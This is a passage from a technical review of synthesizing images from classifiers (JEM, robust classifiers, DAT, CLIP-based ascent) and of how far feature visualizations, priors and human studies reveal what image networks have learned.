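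On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9 percent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.8 percent for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Leaving out batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations, accounted for 2.2 points of the difference. JEM's pictures had an FID of 38.4, worse than the 25.5 of SNGAN, a GAN from the previous year. Accuracy also depended on how the objective was split, and it fell to 30.1 percent when Grathwohl and colleagues trained the same network to maximize log p(x|y) instead.

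They also repeated the classic search from random pixels, looking for an image with a probability above 0.9 for "car". The ordinary network produced unstructured noise, while JEM produced images with visible parts of cars. The search maximized only p(y|x), without using the learned p(x), so the class probabilities themselves must have changed. This is possible because both parts of the objective train the same weights.

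The main weakness is unstable training. Runs regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart them with lower learning rates or more regularization. Each of the 20 sampling steps also takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. *JEM++* made training faster and more stable, partly by starting the sampler from an estimate of the photographs' distribution instead of random pixels. A later model, SADA-JEM, reached an FID of 9.41 on CIFAR-10. But none of these models worked with images wider than 32 pixels.

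In principle, sampling from the learned p(x,y) restores variety, because the model has to cover all the photographs. The published results are not enough to tell whether it does. FID combines quality and variety in one score, and Grathwohl and colleagues kept only the 10% of class-conditional samples with the highest class probability. Such a filter favours images far from the other classes.

### Plain ascent on a robust classifier

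Adversarial training replaces the loss on each photograph with the loss after the worst small change:

minimize E[ max_(‖δ‖≤ε) loss(x + δ, y) ]

At every training step, an inner search looks for the harmful change δ, and the network learns to classify the altered photograph correctly. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a standard ResNet-50 this way, then generated ImageNet pictures by following the gradient of its cross-entropy loss for a chosen class. They used no generator, smoothness penalty or other regularizer on the picture, and many of the results are recognizable animals and objects. They also added stripes, grass or sky to chosen parts of a photograph by following the gradient that increased the activation of single inner units.

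Santurkar and colleagues measured their pictures with the Inception Score, which is high if the Inception network is confident about each picture and the pictures together cover many classes. The pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for the GAN BigGAN and 332 for real photographs. They did far worse on FID, where lower is better, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues say the two measures disagree because the pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to carry over to other classifiers. The classifier used to make the pictures was only 45 percent accurate.

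The Inception Score does not measure variety within a class either. A method that repeated one perfect picture per class would get an excellent score.

The variety in these pictures comes from the starting images. For each class, Santurkar and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the training photographs, drew a blurry starting image from it, and limited how far the search could move from that image. In the one-pixel model, starts drawn from class A with a limit of 1 would all move 1 to the right, so the results would have mean 2 instead of 1 but the same spread as the class. The ascent therefore adds the features of the class, while the differences in colour and layout come from the starts. The starts also act as a rough prior, because the search must stay near them. Santurkar and colleagues suggest using several normal distributions per class to capture more kinds of image, much as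 the work on facets used several averages.

### Why robustness helps

One explanation is that robust training turns the gradient towards directions in which photographs actually vary. Two pixels are enough to see how this could work. Suppose pixel 1 has a mean of +1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1. Pixel 2 hardly varies, with means of +0.01 and −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Both pixels separate the classes equally well, and Bayes' rule gives

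log p(A|x)/p(B|x) = 2x₁ + 200x₂

The gradient is 100 times larger for pixel 2, so a search changes almost only that pixel and soon gives it values that no image has. If an adversary can change each image by a total length of 0.1, pixel 2 becomes almost useless to the classifier, because 0.1 is five times the distance between the pixel's class means. The best linear classifier under this attack gives pixel 2 about a tenth of pixel 1's weight, so the search mainly changes pixel 1.

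Pixel 2 represents the fine patterns in photographs. *MAGIC* (2022), which generates images from a mildly robust classifier, attributes the general version of this idea to Kim and colleagues and calls it a conjecture. It contrasts the conjecture with another view, that robust training makes the network learn more high-level features. The two views are compatible, since a network that cannot rely on fine patterns has to rely on larger ones. In the toy example, robustness corrects the direction of the search, but the search can still go too far along pixel 1 because robustness doesn't supply a p(x) to stop it.

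The other explanation treats robust training as a hidden form of energy-based training. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability of Adversarial Training* (2022) argues that adversarial images play the same role as JEM's samples. In adversarial training, an inner search starts from photographs and finds images near them, and training lowers the implied density at those images. JEM starts its search from noise instead.

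Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, define the energy of an image and its class as minus the logit, and compare each CIFAR-10 photograph with its adversarially altered copy.

| Training | Average energy gap | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 43.64% |
| Adversarial | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| EB-JDAT, their own method | 0.89 | 66.12% |

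Smaller gaps go with greater robustness, but this is weaker evidence about an image model because the logits have a free offset. The adversarial loss also depends only on class probabilities, so adding the same g(x) to every logit would change every energy in the table without changing the accuracies. If g sets the log-sum-exp to zero, the energy equals the cross-entropy loss and the gap measures how much the attack raised that loss, which we would expect to be less for more robust classifiers.

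Their test of the separate training terms is more informative. With the robust cross-entropy alone, pictures sampled from the implied density had an FID of 173.5. Adding a term that matches the energies of photographs and their altered copies, and so constrains the offset, lowered the FID to 42.6. Adding JEM's samples as well lowered it only to 39.7. Adversarial images can thus provide most of the benefit of JEM's samples, as the energy-based account predicts, but only if the loss includes the energy itself. The first of these networks collapsed during training, however, so the comparison is not clean.

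Santurkar and colleagues could get recognizable pictures without such a term because they maximized the class probability, which the offset does not affect. Their starting images probably helped too. Jiang, Wang and colleagues report that pictures from one robust classifier have an FID of 30.7 when the starting images are built by principal component analysis, and 177.9 when they are drawn from a normal distribution for each class.

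### Robust and energy-based training together

EB-JDAT combines the two kinds of training, but Jiang, Wang and colleagues tested it on only 100 ImageNet classes, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, because adversarial training on the full dataset takes so much computation. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached all 1,000 classes at 256 by 256 pixels with Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), described in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*. DAT first appeared in October 2025 as *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*.

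DAT starts from a classifier that has already had adversarial training and continues for about one more pass through ImageNet or less. It keeps the robust cross-entropy and adds a second task, which is to tell photographs from generated images. The log-sum-exp F(x) serves as the logit for "photograph":

loss = −log σ(F(photograph)) − log(1 − σ(F(generated image)))

The function σ(F) = 1/(1 + e^(−F)) turns F into a probability. To make a generated image, DAT starts with a photograph from Open Images, a collection whose labels do not overlap with ImageNet's. It then takes up to T gradient ascent steps on the logit of a random class, without adding noise. Once the network separates the two kinds of image well, the gradient of this loss shrinks, so F does not grow without limit the way it can in JEM. Yin and colleagues report that none of their runs diverged.

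The table gives their ImageNet results, along with those of EGC, a hybrid that Guo, Ma and colleagues (2023) built on a diffusion model. Robust accuracy is accuracy under attacks of limited total length.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.9% | 40.0% | 15.1 |
| ResNet-50 | DAT, T = 15 | 61.3% | 40.0% | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50 | DAT, T = 30 | 56.0% | 37.1% | 5.3 |
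| ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial | 78.3% | 33.4% | 44.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | DAT, T = 110 | 75.8% | 56.4% | 3.3 |
| EGC | Diffusion | 78.9% | 13.6% | 6.1 |

An FID of 3.3 is better than the 4.6 of Dhariwal and Nichol's guided diffusion model, though newer generators have reached 1.7. It is a large advance on JEM, which never worked at this size. Taking more steps in training improves the pictures but lowers the ResNet's accuracy by several points. The large rise in the ConvNeXt's robust accuracy may be partly due to a change in the attacks used for training. Its first training had defended it against changes limited at each pixel, and DAT switched to the kind of attack used in the test.

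Some of the image quality comes from the starting photographs. They already have natural colours, lighting and layouts, so the search only has to make them look like members of a class. Yin and colleagues chose the number of search steps for each network by trying several values, and for the ConvNeXt without DAT the best number was zero. Its FID of 44.5 is therefore the FID of the unaltered Open Images photographs. Yin and colleagues also trained a version that starts from random pixels, and they describe its pictures as being of reasonable quality.

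DAT does not learn p(x) in the joint model's sense. *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, by Yin, Li and Rohde, had already argued that this kind of training finds only the support of the data, the set of images that can occur at all. The paper proves that, with unlimited capacity and data and a perfect inner search, F is zero for every possible photograph and at most zero elsewhere. On photographs, the logit then equals log p(y|x), as in the third row of the offset table. A common photograph and a very rare one therefore get the same density. In the one-pixel model every x is possible, so an ideal DAT would not stop the search at all. DAT can work for photographs because almost all arrangements of pixels lie outside the support.

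Once the search reaches a convincing photograph of the class, little pushes it on towards a single peak, so different starts can end in different pictures. An FID of 3.3 would be hard to reach if the images were repetitive. But how often each kind of image appears depends on the starts and the number of steps, not on a learned density. Yin and colleagues observe that the short search behaves like a sampler in practice, but their proof does not cover this.

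### An ordinary network and a different search

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used CLIP without changing the network or its training. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of 512 numbers, and they searched for an image whose list points in the same direction as that of a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". Although CLIP is not a softmax classifier with a fixed list of classes, an ordinary search over the image's pixels fails in the same way, producing noise.

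Their search stores the picture as a sum of components at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224:

image = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ_r resize(P_r) )

Here P_r is the component with r by r pixels, resize enlarges it to full size, and tanh keeps the brightness within range. Gradient ascent adjusts all the components together. Fort and Whitaker take the results as evidence that generative knowledge is hidden in every discriminative model. They also call the sum of resolutions a "multi-resolution prior".

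It does act as one, because it changes how fast the search moves in each direction. The sum excludes no picture and leaves the best possible image unchanged, since the finest component can hold any picture. Suppose that brightening any pixel would help by the same small amount. The one-pixel component adds up the gradients from all 50,176 positions and applies the total to the whole picture, which brightens tens of thousands of times faster than it would through separate pixels. A fine checkerboard isn't sped up this way, because its light and dark squares cancel in every coarser component.

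The connection with a Gaussian prior is exact in a simple case. Leave out the tanh, assume that the gradient c stays constant, and let K be the matrix that describes this speeding-up. After n steps of size η from a blank start, the picture is x = nηKc. The same picture maximizes

c·x − xᵀK⁻¹x / (2nη)

The second term is the logarithm of a Gaussian prior under which broad patterns are common and fine ones rare, like the prior behind blurring. This term weakens as n grows, so stopping early is part of the method, and Fort and Whitaker ran only 100 steps. The match is approximate because the real gradient changes during the optimization, but the sum of resolutions clearly favours some images over others even before a subject is chosen.

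The method also regularizes the search by averaging the gradient at each step over three CLIP networks and over 32 copies of the picture, shifted by up to 56 pixels and with noise added. In Fort and Whitaker's comparison, optimizing plain pixels produced noise-like patterns. Adding the shifts, noise and several networks produced partial structure, and the pictures became coherent only when the resolutions were added too. They found that the method needs both the resolutions and the shifts and noise, but that one network is enough.

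CLIP must hold a lot of information about how things look, since a preference for broad patterns could not by itself produce an image of a volcano. But the claim about every discriminative model goes further than the evidence. Some CLIP networks made very poor generators, for reasons that Fort and Whitaker could not identify. They also had to steer the search away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because otherwise the images tended to contain the requested words as text. The written word "volcano" is strong evidence for the caption but rarely appears in photographs of volcanoes, so the most convincing image still differs from the most typical one.

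Fort and Whitaker judge their pictures by eye and report no FID. To show how much the results vary, they include four runs for each of two texts. The volcano pictures differ in lighting, viewpoint and detail but share the structure of the plume, which Fort and Whitaker count as a sign of consistency. Nguyen and colleagues saw similarly small differences among their cardoon pictures, and neither group's search samples from a distribution.

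## Does the picture show the classifier or the prior?

Every image prior, from Fort and Whitaker's sum of resolutions to a diffusion model, favours some pictures over others regardless of the chosen class. Someone using these pictures to study a classifier therefore has to know which parts depend on the classifier and which the prior would have produced anyway.

### What a perfect classifier would show

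Suppose a classifier's probabilities and the image prior are both exactly right. Then p(x)p(y|x)/p(y) is the true distribution of images of class y, and samples from it are ordinary photographs of the class in their usual proportions. One perfect classifier might recognize wolves by the shape of the head and another by the fur, but both would give the same samples, which would show what wolves look like but not how either network recognizes them.

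*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) makes a similar argument. It starts from the same identity and warns that a prior fitted too closely to some set of data "could hide interesting failure modes" of the classifier. The paper doesn't discuss the case of the perfect classifier, but it follows directly.

Real classifiers make mistakes, so the question is whether the samples show them. Write p̂(y|x) for the probability that an imperfect classifier gives, and q(x|y) for the distribution of samples that it produces together with an exact prior. Dividing q(x|y) by the true distribution gives

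q(x|y) / p(x|y) = c · p̂(y|x) / p(y|x)

where c is the same for every image of the class. The prior cancels. If the classifier gives one kind of photograph twice its correct probability and is right about the rest, that kind appears twice as often relative to the others. An exact prior therefore does not hide mistakes about images that occur.

A classifier's reliance on the background can be hard to spot. Suppose 80 of 100 wolf photographs and 20 of 100 husky photographs contain snow, and a classifier uses only the presence of snow to tell the animals apart. It gives "wolf" a probability of 0.8 when it detects snow and 0.2 when it doesn't.

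| Photograph | Number | Share of "wolf" samples, perfect classifier | Share of "wolf" samples, snow classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 80 | 80% | 64% |
| Wolf on grass | 20 | 20% | 4% |
| Husky in snow | 20 | 0% | 16% |
| Husky on grass | 80 | 0% | 16% |

A third of the second classifier's samples show huskies, which is evidence of a fault. Snow appears in 80 percent of the samples from each classifier, so it isn't evidence of one. A search that returned only the most common kind of picture would miss the fault, because it would produce a wolf in snow for both classifiers.

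A prior can hide a classifier's mistakes about images that never occur. Suppose the one-pixel classifier is correct except that it gives class A a probability of 1 whenever x is below −8. With the true prior, only about one sample in 800 billion would come from that region. A search with no prior would find the fault at once if it happened to start at −9.

With an exact prior, one could get the same samples without synthesizing anything, by picking photographs at random and keeping each one with probability p̂(y|x). The photographs that remain would follow q(x|y). Olah and colleagues arrange visualization methods on a scale from no regularization to photographs from a dataset, with learned priors next to the photographs. They observe that a search with a strong image model becomes similar to a search through the dataset, and that it may be unclear what came from the network and what from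 the prior. In their view, weak regularization avoids misleading correlations but produces pictures that have less to do with how people use the network.

### Faults that appeared in the pictures

In practice no prior is exact, and some of the classifier's faults do appear in the pictures. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a possible programming error that reorders the colour channels of every picture before it reaches the network. Accuracy figures and heatmaps might not reveal it. To test whether activation maximization would, they trained CaffeNet on ImageNet photographs with reordered channels, so that red became green and green became blue. They then visualized its units with DGN-AM, which searches over the codes of an image generator, and the pictures had the swapped colours.

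DGN-AM produces natural colours for an ordinary CaffeNet, so the swapped colours must come from the classifier. But the test succeeded partly because the prior was loose. An exact prior could not have produced swapped colours, because real photographs don't have them. With one, the fault would have appeared only indirectly, as naturally coloured photographs of the wrong things. A colour swap is also much easier to see than most faults because it affects every picture and every class.

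In the survey's second case, Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". To their surprise, they got branches and trees without birds. DGN-AM can draw birds, so the generator probably wasn't the cause. But searches with whole sentences had failed in other ways before, so a missing object alone proves little. They therefore took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly, and removed the bird with an image editor. The caption still mentioned a bird. They conclude that the network had learned a strong correlation between birds and branches, in either the part that processes images or the part that writes sentences.

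A network that classifies activities in video clips gave a similar result. The clips synthesized to excite its outputs looked like unrelated frames, from a basketball game for example, with no continuous movement. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the frames of real clips, the network still gave similar labels, so it made little use of frame order. In both cases, the synthesized images led to a hypothesis that an experiment on real images confirmed.

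These are single cases that the survey chose because they worked. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes a more systematic test, in which researchers planted twelve faults of three types, known as trojans, in a network. Each trojan makes the network give a wrong label when a particular trigger appears in the picture. Because the researchers know the triggers, they can measure how well a tool helps people identify them. Seven existing synthesis methods did better than heatmaps, but they left much room for improvement.

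### Faults that a prior can hide

The 2019 survey also warns that a powerful prior raises the risk of misleading pictures, because a feature may come from either the prior or the network. Nguyen and colleagues partly address this concern. They found that the generator in DGN-AM could draw unrealistic images, including blurry, cut-up and colour-swapped ones, so it does not force every result to look like a photograph. The generator's range is therefore wide, but it may not include everything a network responds to.

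The problem is worse for comparisons between networks. According to the survey, a prior may favour one network or dataset. DGN-AM's generator is an obvious candidate because it learned to produce images from CaffeNet's activations. If its pictures for CaffeNet look clearer than those for another network, the generator's training may be the reason. Different networks also tend to need different search settings, which adds another difference unrelated to what the networks learned.

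A prior can also lack the class altogether. According to Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *An Adversarial Framework for Generating Unseen Images by Activation Maximization*, most methods that search with a GAN need some images of the target class in the GAN's training set. Without them, the methods tend to draw whichever familiar class excites the target output most. The one-pixel model behaves similarly. If the prior knows only class B, it is a bell curve centred on −1, and the sum of the two gradients is

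−(x + 1) + (1 − tanh x) = −x − tanh x

which is zero only at x = 0. A search for class A then ends at an image halfway between the classes, even though the classifier has correct probabilities for A everywhere.

This seems to conflict with the Plug and Play result for scenes, in which a generator trained on ImageNet drew alleys and hotel rooms for a scene classifier. The generator could probably draw them because ImageNet photographs have streets and rooms in their backgrounds, even though ImageNet has no classes for these scenes. If the training images contained nothing that looked like a class, the generator would not have learned any features it could use to draw it.

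Zhang and colleagues deliberately removed all information about the target class from the images and trained a new GAN, ProbeGAN, with the classifier's activation as part of its objective. ProbeGAN has one discriminator for the classes with photographs and another that covers all classes without using labels. If the removal is complete, any feature specific to the missing class must come from the classifier, so the pictures are better evidence of what the classifier has learned. Zhang and colleagues report much better images of unseen classes than earlier methods produced. However, each such test needs a newly trained generator.

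Diffusion models don't remove the risk. Zhou and colleagues, whose EnergyDPS pictures raters found the clearest, acknowledge that a prior on natural images can favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural evidence that matters to the network. Such evidence may include the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found useful for classification. A diffusion model can reproduce these patterns to the extent that they occur in photographs, but people looking at the samples won't see them. Zhou and colleagues also distinguish interpretability from realism. They use natural images as the reference because people can inspect them, and suggest a different reference for data that people can't interpret in raw form, such as seismic waveforms.

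### What a maximum can establish

A visualization can also misrepresent the classifier for reasons other than the prior. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations show arbitrary pictures while it processes photographs almost as before. In one altered network, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. This works because the images at every stage of a typical search differ from photographs, so a network can respond to them differently.

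They conclude that an auditor who did not train the network, such as a regulator, cannot rely on feature visualization. They concede that such deception may rarely be plausible in practice, and use it mainly to prove that visualizations can be unrelated to a network's ordinary behaviour. Their experiments used the method of Olah and colleagues, which has no learned prior. A prior that kept the search close to photographs would presumably make such manipulation harder, but they did not test that.

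They also looked for a similar gap in an unaltered InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). For each class, they compared the activations from a visualization with those from photographs in every layer. They scaled the similarity so that 0 is typical of photographs of different classes and 1 is typical of photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored about 0, meaning that a "cat" visualization was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

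The gap is unsurprising in the earliest layers, since a picture may have the right parts in unusual colours and textures. But it extended to layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues infer that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a natural photograph and strengthens what excites a chosen feature. The resulting pictures did well on the same test, and some were even more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. So not all synthesized images fail the test, though part of the similarity here may come from the starting photograph.

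The perfect-classifier argument shows a weakness in the test. A method that ignored the network and returned a random photograph of the right class would score 1. Geirhos and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient. A strong prior should make the test easier to pass, whether or not the picture gives more information about the network.

Their theorem asks what someone can predict about a unit from its visualization alone. It makes three assumptions:

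- The unit is a function f that assigns every image an activation between 0 and 1. Each pixel value in the image also lies between 0 and 1.
- The visualization supplies the images with the lowest and highest activation, along with those two activations, and nothing else.
- The error of a prediction is its largest error over all possible images.

Predicting the midpoint of the unit's range for every image limits the error to half that range, and the theorem states that no method can guarantee a smaller error. For every f and every way of making predictions, there is another function with the same visualization for which the error is at least half the range. This is true of neural networks, including those trained to minimize a loss, and even of functions known to increase steadily with every pixel value.

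A function's minimum and maximum do not determine its values in between, even for an image with one pixel. Suppose that f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. It might rise sharply just after 0 or stay low until just before 1, so its value at x = 0.5 could be close to 1 or close to 0. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for most of the families of functions they consider, knowing these extremes is not even enough to be sure whether the activation for a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. They examine three guarantees, which are predicting the activation exactly, predicting it approximately, and telling which extreme it is closer to. All three are possible only for constant functions and for straight lines with a single input.

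The theorem is about guarantees in the worst case. It does not show that visualizations are useless for the units that training actually produces. It also covers only the two extremes, whereas a sampler aims at a whole distribution. With the tilted distribution q_β(x) = p(x)e^(βs(x))/Z, taking logarithms gives

s(x) = (1/β) log(q_β(x)/p(x)) + constant

Someone who knew q_β and p exactly would therefore know how the activation differs between any two images that can occur. A few dozen samples don't provide that much information, and the activation on images that the prior excludes remains unknown. But there is no general barrier like the one the theorem sets for a single maximum.

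### Can people predict what a unit does?

Experiments with people can measure how much a visualization helps them understand the units of a real network. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with ten participants. They saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least, and then had to say which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. In some trials the example images came from the method of Olah and colleagues, and in others they were ImageNet photographs.

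With synthetic examples, people chose correctly 82 percent of the time. With photographs they reached 92 percent, were more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, with 72 percent correct for synthetic examples and 91 percent for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations gave only slightly better results than random ones, and people still did better with photographs.

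Borowski and colleagues meant the photographs as a simple baseline. An obvious objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. The researchers reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is fair, but it means a picture cannot score better on the test by showing something that photographs lack. The two test photographs also came from opposite ends of the activation range, which makes the task easier than most real uses.

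In a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues chose a task that should favour synthetic images, because supporters of synthesis argue that it separates the cause of a response from things that merely accompany it, such as a dog's eye from the rest of the face. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a different place. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, the other as little as possible. The 323 participants, recruited online, had to say which copy activated the unit more. Each participant saw only one kind of example.

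| Examples shown | Which photograph activates the unit? | Which covered copy activates it more? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |

Synthetic images helped a little compared with no examples, but no more than photographs did. Mixing the two kinds, or blurring everything in a photograph except the most important patch, made no significant difference. Two simple rules that ignore the unit reached 63 percent: choose the copy in which the main object is still visible, or choose the copy whose square covers the more uniform area. The two lead authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants.

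People's accuracy varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. They did well with any kind of example for some units, such as one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but were close to chance for most. A fixed-size square may also cover too much or too little of the part that matters, which would limit how well anyone could do.

Both studies used InceptionV1 and the hand-designed regularization of Olah and colleagues, so they are not evidence about learned priors. In later work, MACO's pictures did better than those from Olah's method on the covering task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that accuracy also depended on the network. Better synthesis can therefore help on this task, but the result does not show how MACO's pictures would compare with photographs. Görgün and colleagues also ran a choice test of the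 earlier kind, and VITAL's pictures did best among the methods they compared.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used the established test on a range of networks and found that single units were no easier to understand with larger models, larger datasets, other architectures or other training schemes. The study assumes that features correspond to single units. If networks spread a feature over many units, even a perfect picture of one unit could confuse people, and neither a better prior nor better sampling would help.

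### Matching the prior to the question

To expose a network's weaknesses, it is best to use no prior, or a very weak one, because a prior can only narrow the search. A single image that the network confidently misclassifies proves that a weakness exists, even if no one would ever photograph such a thing. But the image does not show how often the network makes such mistakes on photographs, and a search that finds nothing does not prove that the network has no weaknesses.

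To check a model, Montavon and colleagues recommend a slightly too weak prior, and suggest that favouring natural colours can be enough. To learn about a concept that the network already predicts correctly, they recommend a slightly too strong prior, because a weak one would allow images that are far from the data and do not represent the concept. Weak priors such as smoothness penalties and fixed wave strengths also suit local features, because they suppress fine noise but leave the unit to determine whether fur, stripes or curves appear. They work poorly for whole objects, because scattered fragments can satisfy them.

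A strong prior is most useful when combined with sampling to show the range of a unit's responses. *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron* (2019) notes that real images don't usually produce very high activations, so it argues for generating many natural-looking images within a chosen activation range, to show what excites a unit moderately as well as what excites it most. Adjusting the strength β in the tilted distribution is one way to do this. Setting β to zero provides a useful control, since the samples then come from the prior alone. If half of those samples show grass, then finding grass in half of the unit's samples is no evidence that the unit responds to grass.

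Where photographs are available, they should appear beside the synthesized pictures, because they did well in the human studies. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining the two, but warn that someone can manipulate a network's top-activating photographs too. They advise using visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it. Confirming a claim requires changing a real image and measuring the network's response, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they removed the bird from the branch.
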